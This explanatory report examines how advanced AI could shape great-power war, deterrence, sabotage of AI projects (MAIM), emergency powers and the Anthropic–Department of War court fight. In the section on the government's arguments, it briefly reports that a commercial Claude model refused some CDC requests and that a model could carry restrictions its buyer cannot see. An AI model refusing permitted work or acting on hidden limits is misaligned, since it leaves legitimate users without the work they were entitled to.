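Fearon himself argues, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI would not change the balance of power as much as the example assumes. A country can conquer a nuclear-armed enemy safely only if it can destroy all the enemy's weapons in a surprise attack, or shoot down nearly everything the enemy launches. To destroy them all, it would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, with no realistic way to test them together. The enemy could make the task harder by using decoys, moving its weapons in random ways that no computer can predict, and disconnecting its control systems from outside networks.

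Missile defence has a similar weakness, because a country can deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater, and a desperate government could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which no great power can safely invade because it has nuclear weapons, even though its economy is tiny and its population is about 7% of America's. If he is right, a country still could not invade China or the United States even if AGI made its economy ten times larger.

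In the example, nuclear weapons raise the cost of war. Even a sudden jump to 0.9 does not lead to an attack if war costs each side more than about 0.16 a year, and most people would put the cost of a nuclear war far above that. Rendall and colleagues reply that governments that fear a decisive shift in power do sometimes risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. They also object that a superintelligence might find methods that Fearon can't imagine. Fearon answers this kind of objection by arguing that nobody can plan for an AGI that can do literally anything, and that some limits, such as the laws of physics, would bind even a superintelligence.

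A government that would risk annihilation to save its capital may not do so for an island, so China and the United States could still fight over Taiwan even though both have nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of such a war. But on balance he expects AGI to favour defenders, because an attacking army has to cross open ground or water where sensors can find it. A commander who suspected that hackers had got into the army's systems might also hesitate to start any complicated operation.

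A false belief that one side could destroy the other's arsenal would also be dangerous. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons might disperse them or let local commanders launch them. Those steps would keep the weapons usable after an attack, but they would make an accidental or panicked launch more likely. Fearon considers a planned first strike improbable and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

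### Sabotage as a substitute for war

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can turn the threat of preventive attack into a source of stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that no country will start a nuclear war if it is sure to be destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that fails, attack the data centre itself. Because each state knows this, none tries. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, because big data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. To keep it stable, they want governments to state which actions would lead to which responses, let rivals see more of what happens in data centres, and build the centres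 far from cities.

The proposal addresses the commitment problem. A rival can't trust a promise that a superintelligent AI will be used only for peaceful purposes. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM, gives the example of Russia hearing such a promise from the United States. Sabotage stops the shift in power, so no promise is needed. Sabotage could also replace a much worse attack. If the weakening state in the earlier example lost only 0.02 a year by carrying out sabotage and its rival did not retaliate, sabotage would be better than war as long as it had at least a 39% chance of preventing the jump.

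Wildeford and Delaney dispute both of those assumptions in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and find that AI does not clearly share any of them. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. A government might hide its project underground or spread it across many sites, and after an attack it could rebuild or move the training run elsewhere. Sabotaging American AI would also be very risky, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China feared that response, its threat of sabotage would not be credible.

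In a comment under the article, a defender of the proposal suggests a clearer rule that no country may hand AI research over to thousands of AIs working without people. He expects such an effort to take months and foreign spies to be able to see it. This rule is better than a general ban on "dangerous" AI, but it was easier to define in 2025 than at the end of 2026. AI has taken over more and more of the work at leading laboratories, and the last few human tasks could disappear without anyone outside noticing.

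The choice of weapon is another problem for the proposal. Mueller notes that it is hard to deter a country from sabotage that nobody can trace to it, but that an attack small enough to hide will probably do limited damage. Bombing a data centre would do more damage, but everyone would know who did it. A threat to retaliate in kind might not prevent the bombing. Mueller compares the losing side in an AI race to a chess player who is happy to give up a rook for a queen, because a country with little to lose in AI would gladly see both sides' AI industries wrecked. The comparison draws on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary on MAIM.

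The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, likewise concludes in *Refining MAIM* that the proposal in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Critics have suggested alternatives that rely less on threats. Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry and defences resilient enough to cope with any outcome, whoever reaches AGI first. Resilience threatens nobody, but it conflicts with MAIM, which only works if each country's AI remains vulnerable.

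### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

A war between great powers may also grow out of a civil war, a proxy war or a war between less powerful states. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines these conflicts. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since its records began in 1946.

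The risk of a great-power war through direct escalation can be estimated by multiplying four things: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers take opposite sides in them, how often that leads to a dangerous confrontation, and how often diplomacy then fails. The last factor is easy to underestimate. If the share of confrontations that diplomats settle falls from 95% to 90%, they still nearly always succeed, but their failure rate doubles, and so does this risk.

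During the Cold War, no proxy war led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues credit this to careful and sometimes lucky crisis management. Leaders had hours to decide, could contact each other, and could deny responsibility for what their clients did. AI could weaken each of these protections, since automated weapons act faster and a fake video could convince a government that its rival had ordered an attack. Kempkey and colleagues give the examples of Sudan, where six outside states are involved, and India and Pakistan, which now have great-power patrons on opposite sides for the first time.

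Smaller wars can also damage relations between great powers that stay out of the fighting, and they let armies test new AI weapons. Kempkey and colleagues report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn on the battlefield. When a weapon works well in one war, every great power has a reason to build it, though wars could become less common if the weapon mainly helps defenders.

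They judge that more small wars would probably raise the risk of a great-power war as AI improves, but they don't estimate by how much. Their judgements assume that smaller states and armed groups will get hold of capable AI. The analysis is most useful for correcting forecasts that consider only a deliberate decision in Washington or Beijing to go to war.

### Leaders who bear little of the cost

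The example treats each state as one person, but a leader may lose much less from a war than the country does. Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli showed in *Political Bias and War* (2007) that this gap can cause wars by itself. Suppose the rival's chance of winning will rise to 0.7. Peace is then worth up to 0.46 to the weakening state, and fighting is worth 0.4, so a leader who shares fully in the country's losses keeps the peace. A leader who bears only 0.02 of the 0.1 cost of war values fighting at 0.48 and therefore attacks.

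Elections and legislatures are supposed to close this gap. The best-known evidence that they do is that established democracies have hardly ever fought each other, a pattern called the democratic peace. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is democracy itself or something that goes with it, such as trade or shared alliances. The pattern has never covered the United States and China, so democratic decline in the United States can't remove it there. That decline matters more for American relations with other democracies. In January 2025, Trump would not rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which is part of the Kingdom of Denmark, a democracy and an American ally.

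Democracies have not clearly been more peaceful toward non-democracies than other states have, but they seem to choose their wars more carefully. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies won more than nine in ten of the wars they started, compared with about six in ten for dictatorships. Alexander Downes later found a smaller advantage after he included draws and reclassified some countries. Democracies also fight preventively when the target looks weak. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. But China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a leader who has to answer to others is more likely to be reminded of that risk.

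In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks classified autocracies by whether a party or military elite could remove the leader and whether civilians or soldiers were in charge. She measured one-man, or personalist, rule with questions such as whether people needed the leader's personal favour to get high office and whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. She then compared how often each type of regime started military disputes with other states in the second half of the twentieth century. Civilian regimes with a strong party elite started them about as rarely as democracies. Military juntas and personalist rulers started them more often.

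Weeks gives several reasons for the difference. Personalist rulers can more easily stay in power after a defeat, they surround themselves with people who tell them what they want to hear, and people who seize power by force tend to think that force works. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after invading Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, though both wars were disasters for Iraq. The Soviet Communist Party, by contrast, removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, two years after he brought the country close to nuclear war over Cuba.

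Her findings don't apply directly to a backsliding democracy. Most of the disputes in her data were threats, shows of force or small clashes, and wars between great powers are too rare for this kind of statistical analysis. No American president controls the security forces or access to office as Saddam did, and American voters turned against the president's party in November 2026, during an unpopular war. Part of the mechanism still applies, however. A president who dismisses officials for disloyalty may hear less bad news, and one who can't run again has less to fear from voters, even if his party still has to face them.

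*Civil Society and the Democratic Peace* (2020), by Håvard Hegre, Michael Bernhard and Jan Teorell, applies more closely to the American case because it uses V-Dem's separate scores for different parts of democracy. It found that checks on the executive and a strong civil society mattered more than elections for avoiding conflict between states. That is worrying for the United States, where the score for checks by the legislature has fallen furthest. But Congress was often a weak check on war long before that decline. Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950, and Barack Obama bombed Libya in 2011, without a vote in Congress to authorise either war.

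The record of other backsliding democracies is too short to settle the question. Hungary under Orbán started no wars. Turkey sent its army into Syria several times after 2016, and India struck Pakistan in 2019 and 2025, but both countries had fought over the same borders and territories when their democracies were stronger.

Weeks's research may be more relevant to China. After Mao's death, senior Communist Party figures shared power and could restrain the leader, which made China one of the more cautious autocracies in her research. Xi Jinping has since abolished the limit on presidential terms and purged many of his top generals. If her findings still hold, China has been moving towards the more warlike kind of autocracy. This shift could matter more for Taiwan than anything that has happened to American democracy, because Beijing would decide whether to invade.

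### Doubts about American promises

Democratic decline in the United States could still affect Beijing's decisions by making American promises less believable. The United States has no treaty that obliges it to defend Taiwan, so deterrence there depends on what Chinese leaders think the president would do. If they wrongly expect him to stay out, they may start a war they would otherwise avoid. Allies who doubt American protection may build up their own forces, and some in South Korea already want nuclear weapons. Such buildups could deter China in the long run, but they could also tempt it to act before the new forces are ready.

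Nationalist governance explains more of these doubts than democratic backsliding does. A president can win a fair election on a promise to spend less on allies, and the courts and Congress have no duty to stop him. Backsliding adds a further problem by making policy depend more on one person. Democratic institutions slow changes in policy, which makes it easier for allies to rely on. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel's *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009) found that autocracies become more likely to break an alliance when a leader with different supporters takes over, whereas democracies don't.

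The same institutions could help with the commitment problem. If the United States were about to build superintelligence, it might promise to share the benefits with China and never to use the technology to overthrow its government. Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe this promise in any case, but they would have more if Congress had written it into law, courts could enforce it and foreign inspectors could check the data centres. A president who could ignore Congress and the courts could offer only a personal promise. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could help make commitments credible by monitoring arms control agreements and perhaps by allowing states to bind themselves in ways that are impossible today.

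Weaker checks on leaders could also make peace easier in one respect. Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians might reject a sensible agreement with China because their opponents would call it surrender to blackmail. A leader with little to fear from critics could sign it. But the next leader could cancel it just as easily, and the weakening state in the example needs terms that will last.

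## How war and emergency extend government power over AI

A war, or the fear of one, gives a government reasons to take control of AI companies and makes courts and legislatures slower to object. Some of that control may be necessary to win the war, but it could outlast the war and leave a few officials in charge of far more capable AI.

### How temporary powers become permanent

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued in *Security* (1998) that an issue becomes a security matter once leaders present it as a threat to survival and enough people agree, a process known as securitisation. The threat may well be real, but even if it isn't, people then accept measures that would normally take years of debate.

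The government next turns to powers that the law reserves for emergencies. Courts and legislatures tend to examine the use of these powers less closely, because judges rarely know as much as the officials who cite secret intelligence, and legislators fear being blamed if they block a measure and an attack follows. But this deference has limits. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks, while the fighting continued.

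Emergency powers often outlast the threat because the people who would have to give them up benefit from them. New agencies have staff and contractors who defend them, and nobody can prove that the danger has passed. The American president can also veto a congressional resolution to end an emergency. For more than 45 years, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis.

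The economic historian Robert Higgs called this pattern a ratchet. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he argued that the American government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. Spending alone gives only weak support for this, since federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. Higgs therefore put more weight on the government's authority. The number of Americans who paid income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and employers have deducted the tax from wages since 1943.

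The ratchet hypothesis is hard to test because nobody knows how large the government would have become in peacetime. The Cold War also began before the United States had fully returned to normal after World War II. Higgs himself found that the severe depression of the 1890s did not lead to a larger government, which he attributed to leaders who believed the government should stay out of the economy. Whether a crisis produces a ratchet therefore depends partly on what those in power want.

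### What happens to democracies under emergency rule

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) tested part of this mechanism across 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. If the chance of decline were 4% in normal times, for example, it would be 7% during an emergency. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59% for the same number of countries over the same years, so the exact size depends on the method of analysis.

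*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) combined records of declared emergencies with V-Dem's democracy scores, which showed 54 cases of substantial decline. The analysis accounted for differences in economic development and inequality. When a decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86% of cases.

These figures do not prove that emergencies cause decline. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a convenient way to do so, and might otherwise have found another. Lührmann and Rooney accept this possibility, comparing emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. A third factor could also cause both. Bjørnskov's *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* finds that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil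 during an economic crisis, which can itself harm democracy.

Emergencies that no leader chose are a better test of how crises affect democracy. Italy and Poland both faced the Covid-19 pandemic, but only Poland's democracy weakened. Its government had already been undermining the country's institutions for years. This suggests that a crisis does the most harm where checks on the government are already weak.

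The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five countries gives examples of emergency powers that persisted. Hungary has been under one emergency or another since 2015, first over migration, then over the pandemic and then over the war in neighbouring Ukraine, and its government has often used the powers for unrelated purposes. Turkey's emergency ended in 2018, but by then the country had adopted a new constitution that lets the president rule by decree. But in South Korea, protesters and parliamentary staff defeated a declaration of martial law in one night in December 2024, helped by soldiers who hesitated to enforce it. The study covers only countries where democracy had declined, so it can't show how often emergencies do harm.

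*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in a law journal, tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mostly by leading governments to build up their security services and by making politics more hostile. If so, formal emergency powers may not be the main problem, and a new AI surveillance system would matter more than the decree that authorised it.

Emergency powers may also encourage war. Rooney's thesis, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, examined 147 constitutions and found that strong emergency powers give democratic leaders an incentive to start conflicts. Rooney used differences in the constitutions' level of detail to separate cause from effect. This method assumes that the level of detail affects conflict only through emergency powers, which is plausible but hard to check.

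### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Neither side disputes these facts, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

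In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make decisions about killing. He also said that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

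Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The war with Iran began the next day, so it did not cause the dispute, although officials may already have been preparing for war. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

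### The two sides' arguments

The government's best argument is that letting a supplier add its own rules gives an unelected private company influence over how the country fights. Voters choose the president, and Congress makes the laws of war and surveillance. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, called the company's influence "an operational veto" in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions. That could be unworkable in battle. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

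The government also argued that it couldn't fully inspect what it was buying. Swingle warned that Claude might have been trained with restrictions unknown to the government. A commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic could also change its rules. Judge Gregory Katsas, one of the appeals judges, pointed out that the department would soon need newer models, which might behave very differently, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

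Anthropic replied that it couldn't see, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and that the department tested each new version before using it. The two restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to the operation and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that if officials distrusted Claude, they could simply stop buying it.

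Democratic control is a strong reason to let the department choose another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. Hegseth's announcement went further and restricted what military suppliers could use in their other work. Democratic control is a weak reason to forbid, for example, a company that makes army uniforms from using Claude for its accounting.

### Why the courts disagreed

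Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Challenges under the newer law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The other case, which also covered the orders of 27 February, went to a trial court in California.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
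|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Suspends the first designation and the wider bans |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Leaves the second designation in force for now |
| 27 August | California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin's March order left the department free to change supplier. The D.C. Circuit's April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) did not decide whether the designation was lawful. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. They weighed this limited financial risk to one company against the harm of judges managing how the military obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". The war therefore helped keep the ban in force for more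 than five months before the court ruled on its legality.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic planned either. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

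Lin doubted the department's reasons largely because of how it had acted. Its four-page assessment of the risk was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael wrote the assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules assign such assessments to its under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department also dropped its claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, and relied instead on the risk of a corrupted update.

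The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in September under a 2018 law that covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. Katsas wrote that the question was what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted Lin's conclusion that the company had no bad motive, but found that the contract dispute, rather than Anthropic's public statements, had led to the ban. It also found that the need for speed justified acting before the company could respond.

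Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts because it appears beside words such as "sabotage." National Law Review warns that the majority's reading could cover ordinary features, such as a software company's ability to cut off customers who don't pay. It could also cover every leading AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

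The courts also drew on different precedents about national security. The April order cited *Trump v. Hawaii*, in which the Supreme Court deferred to the president in 2018. Lin relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York*, in which the Supreme Court rejected an official explanation as contrived in 2019. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* tries to reconcile the two and, as its title indicates, argues that judges should defer to real expertise but not to pretext. This is a sensible rule for AI, but it works only if judges can see how officials reached their decision, which secrecy can prevent.

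On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

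For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in defence work. Other agencies can still use Anthropic's products, and so can contractors in their non-defence work. Some parts of the government wanted Anthropic's products. The National Security Agency started using the company's Mythos model around April, according to news reports that Lin cites.

The ban has not crippled Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion. But the California court had blocked the harshest measures, which Anthropic estimated could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A smaller company might have accepted the department's terms before a judge could rule.

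### From contracts to nationalisation

A contract gives the government the least control, because either side can end it. The Defense Production Act gives it more, by letting the president require companies to fill government orders before others. Congress passed the act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and has renewed it many times, so it is an example of a wartime power that lasted. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, and President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025.

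It is unclear whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Existing regulations let a supplier reject an order if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have relied on that rule, but the government could have replied that terms written for the military are not regular terms.

The government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for roughly $9 billion, mostly grants it had already promised, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions. Two months earlier it had received a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it more control than its Intel stake because the president can veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad.

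Full nationalisation would be expensive, because the constitution requires the government to pay owners for property it takes. Anthropic alone would cost roughly as much as a year of American defence spending. But the government can run companies without buying them. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 and returned them in March 1920, more than a year after the fighting ended. Congress then regulated them more tightly than before the war, which broadly fits Higgs's ratchet.

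The table compares these forms of control, along with a joint project in which companies pool their staff and chips under government direction.

| Form of control | Likely effect on speed | Who decides how the AI is used |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Slightly faster, because it brings in money | The company and the government, either of which can refuse |
| Ban on a supplier | Little effect on AI progress, but slower military use | Officials, though a company can refuse and bear the cost |
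| Defense Production Act | Faster for the government's projects, slower for other customers | The president and officials |
| Equity stake | Faster if it brings in new money | Mostly the company, unless the stake carries a veto |
| Joint project | Faster at first, with less competition later | A small group of officials and executives |
| Nationalisation | Probably slower at first | The president and appointees, within limits set by Congress |

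A joint project would gain most of its speed from pooling chips. If three companies with equal compute combined it, the project would have three times as much as each had alone. A company whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would need about 14 months to triple it. But this gain comes only once, and the companies would have to stop serving some customers to achieve it. The project would also lose the benefit of rival teams trying different ideas. Moving researchers to secure sites and checking their backgrounds would take months, and some would leave.

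Competition between companies also affects who can refuse the government. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI, but it did make the dispute public and bring in judges. In a single national project, there would be no outside company to refuse. Staff could still object or resign, but telling the public why might be a crime.

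### The government project that Aschenbrenner predicted

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected leading companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps working with the government as Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon, and their best researchers to move to a secure site. He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that a chief executive should not hold such power. He preferred a military chain of command under a constitution whose checks and balances have lasted more than two centuries.

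That last argument is stronger against private control than for a secret project. A chief executive answers to a board and investors, whereas a president answers to voters, Congress and the courts. But secrecy weakens all three checks, and Congress had already become a weaker check by 2025. If the checks failed, a single project would make it easier to use AI in a coup.

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended part of what he had forecast, a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. But by early December 2026 the leading companies were still private and competing, and no merged project had been announced. His deadline has not passed, so the forecast could still come true.

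The government has instead relied mainly on agreements. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Its commitments are voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

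The accord should slow development only slightly, because it leaves the companies in charge of their own research. Outside auditors could also let more people see what happens inside the companies. The accord is voluntary, but less so if companies expect the government to punish them for refusing, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives it a way to do that. Companies may also have their own reasons to sign, such as wanting common standards that bind their competitors.

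A war with China could quickly turn these arrangements into something closer to Aschenbrenner's project. The government would want priority over scarce chips, tighter security and faster military use, and it could demand all three under existing laws. Congress could limit the lasting effects by setting an end date for new powers in advance, so that keeping them would require another vote.

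## How democratic decline and nationalist policy affect the pace of AI

The evidence suggests that democratic decline does some harm to innovation over a decade or more, which could slow AI down. Many people expect this harm because rulers of unfree societies punish the criticism that research depends on and can seize the profits of anyone who succeeds. But these rulers can also speed up a particular technology they want. Over the next few years, American policies on immigration, research, trade and construction will probably affect AI more than the form of government does.

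### Democracy, academic freedom and innovation

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 25 years after a country becomes democratic, its income per person is 20% to 25% higher than it would otherwise have been. The estimate is based on more than a hundred transitions to democracy between 1960 and 2010. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, and part of the growth that follows is simply recovery, so the paper adjusts for each country's recent economic record. A separate test suggests an effect in the same range, using only the regional waves in which countries with similar political histories became democratic at about the same time.

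That is less than 1% a year, and little of it seems to come from new technology. Democracies carried out more economic reforms, collected more taxes and sent more children to school, but Acemoglu and colleagues found no evidence that democracy raised total factor productivity, the measure closest to innovation. The study also classifies every country as either democratic or undemocratic, so it can't measure the effect of a partial decline like the American one.

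*Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) compared V-Dem's academic freedom scores with patent records in 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. When a country's score rose by one standard deviation, roughly a third of the whole scale, its patent applications were 41% higher two years later. Citations to its patents, a rough sign of quality, were 29% higher after five years.

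A third factor, such as general political freedom, could explain both changes. Adjusting for income, population and migration reduced the 41% to about 32%. The researchers also tried to rule out a third factor by using a country's past level of democracy to predict its academic freedom. That method works only if democracy affects patents through academic freedom alone, and they acknowledge evidence against this. Their estimates for citations range from 29% to 216%, depending on the method, which suggests that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

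China doesn't fit the theory well. V-Dem's experts rate its academic freedom below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the country files a very large number of patents. Some of these patents are worth little, because local governments have paid companies to file them. But Chinese laboratories make some of the world's best AI models, so low academic freedom doesn't prevent advanced work.

Academic freedom in the United States fell by 0.15 between 2011 and 2021, before the current administration took office. The researcher Paul Momtaz predicted that the decline over that decade would reduce innovation by 5% to 8% in the leading scientific countries, according to the University of Luxembourg. An effect of that size would be hard to notice in AI, where the supply of compute has more than doubled every year.

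### Backsliding in American states

American states run their own elections, so researchers can compare states where democracy weakened with states where it did not. *The economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 2000 to 2023, using an index that covers gerrymandering, waiting times at polling stations and obstacles to voting. Between 18 and 33 states had a period of backsliding, depending on how large a fall in the index was required.

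In the states where democracy backslid, businesses spent less on research and inventors received fewer patents. Poverty and inequality rose, but the effect on average income disappeared in one of the checks. The study uses the states that never backslid to estimate the economic trends all states shared, which is better than a simple before-and-after comparison. It still can't easily separate the effects of weaker elections from those of other policies the same state governments adopted. Companies may also have moved their laboratories from one state to another, in which case the country as a whole lost little research.

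Studies of national governments give mixed results. The full version of the paper cites research that finds slower growth under populist leaders, and other research that finds autocracy harms the economy mostly in countries where one person or a small elite holds power. It also cites an analysis that found no effect of Trump's first term on the American economy.

### How repression can pay for innovation

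Autocrats can buy a lot of a technology they want. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied this in China, where local police buy facial recognition from private companies. The study combined police contracts with records of new software and local unrest. The unrest data covered 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020, according to MIT News.

The researchers showed that police bought more facial recognition in the months after protests. To test whether it reduced unrest, they used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but doesn't affect police budgets. Good weather increased unrest less in places where the police had bought an unusually large amount of AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and buying cameras along with the AI cut it by half.

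The study found that within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. The companies were also more likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police contracts give a company access to huge collections of faces and video, which it can use to train products for other buyers.

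Part of the gain may come from having any government contract, so Beraja and colleagues compared these companies with others that had won contracts from non-police agencies in similar places. The police contracts still led to more software, but adjusting for the size of the company and the contract reduced the difference from about ten products to about four. In one version of that test, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers consider this adjustment too strict because the money is one of the ways a contract helps.

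The study covers only facial recognition, and most of the products were small improvements. It can't show whether the same engineers would have achieved more in another field. The researchers don't claim that repression is the main source of China's success in AI. Their result may also apply less to today's language models, which learn mostly from text, code and practice on difficult tasks. Police video is much less useful for training these models, and censorship limits some of what a Chinese model can output.

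These studies are compatible, because freer countries may innovate more on average even if autocracies do well in the few fields their rulers care about. Beraja and colleagues cite Soviet aerospace and chemistry in imperial Germany as examples. Advanced AI is now a priority for the governments of both China and the United States, so political control is more likely to misdirect money within the field than to leave it underfunded.

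### China's crackdown on technology companies

In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant from selling its shares to the public, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. Over the next two years they fined Alibaba, investigated the ride-hailing company DiDi and banned most for-profit tutoring. Technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, according to an interview in Project Syndicate with the legal scholar Angela Zhang. She says the campaign produced few benefits, strengthened the established companies and scared investors away from consumer technology.

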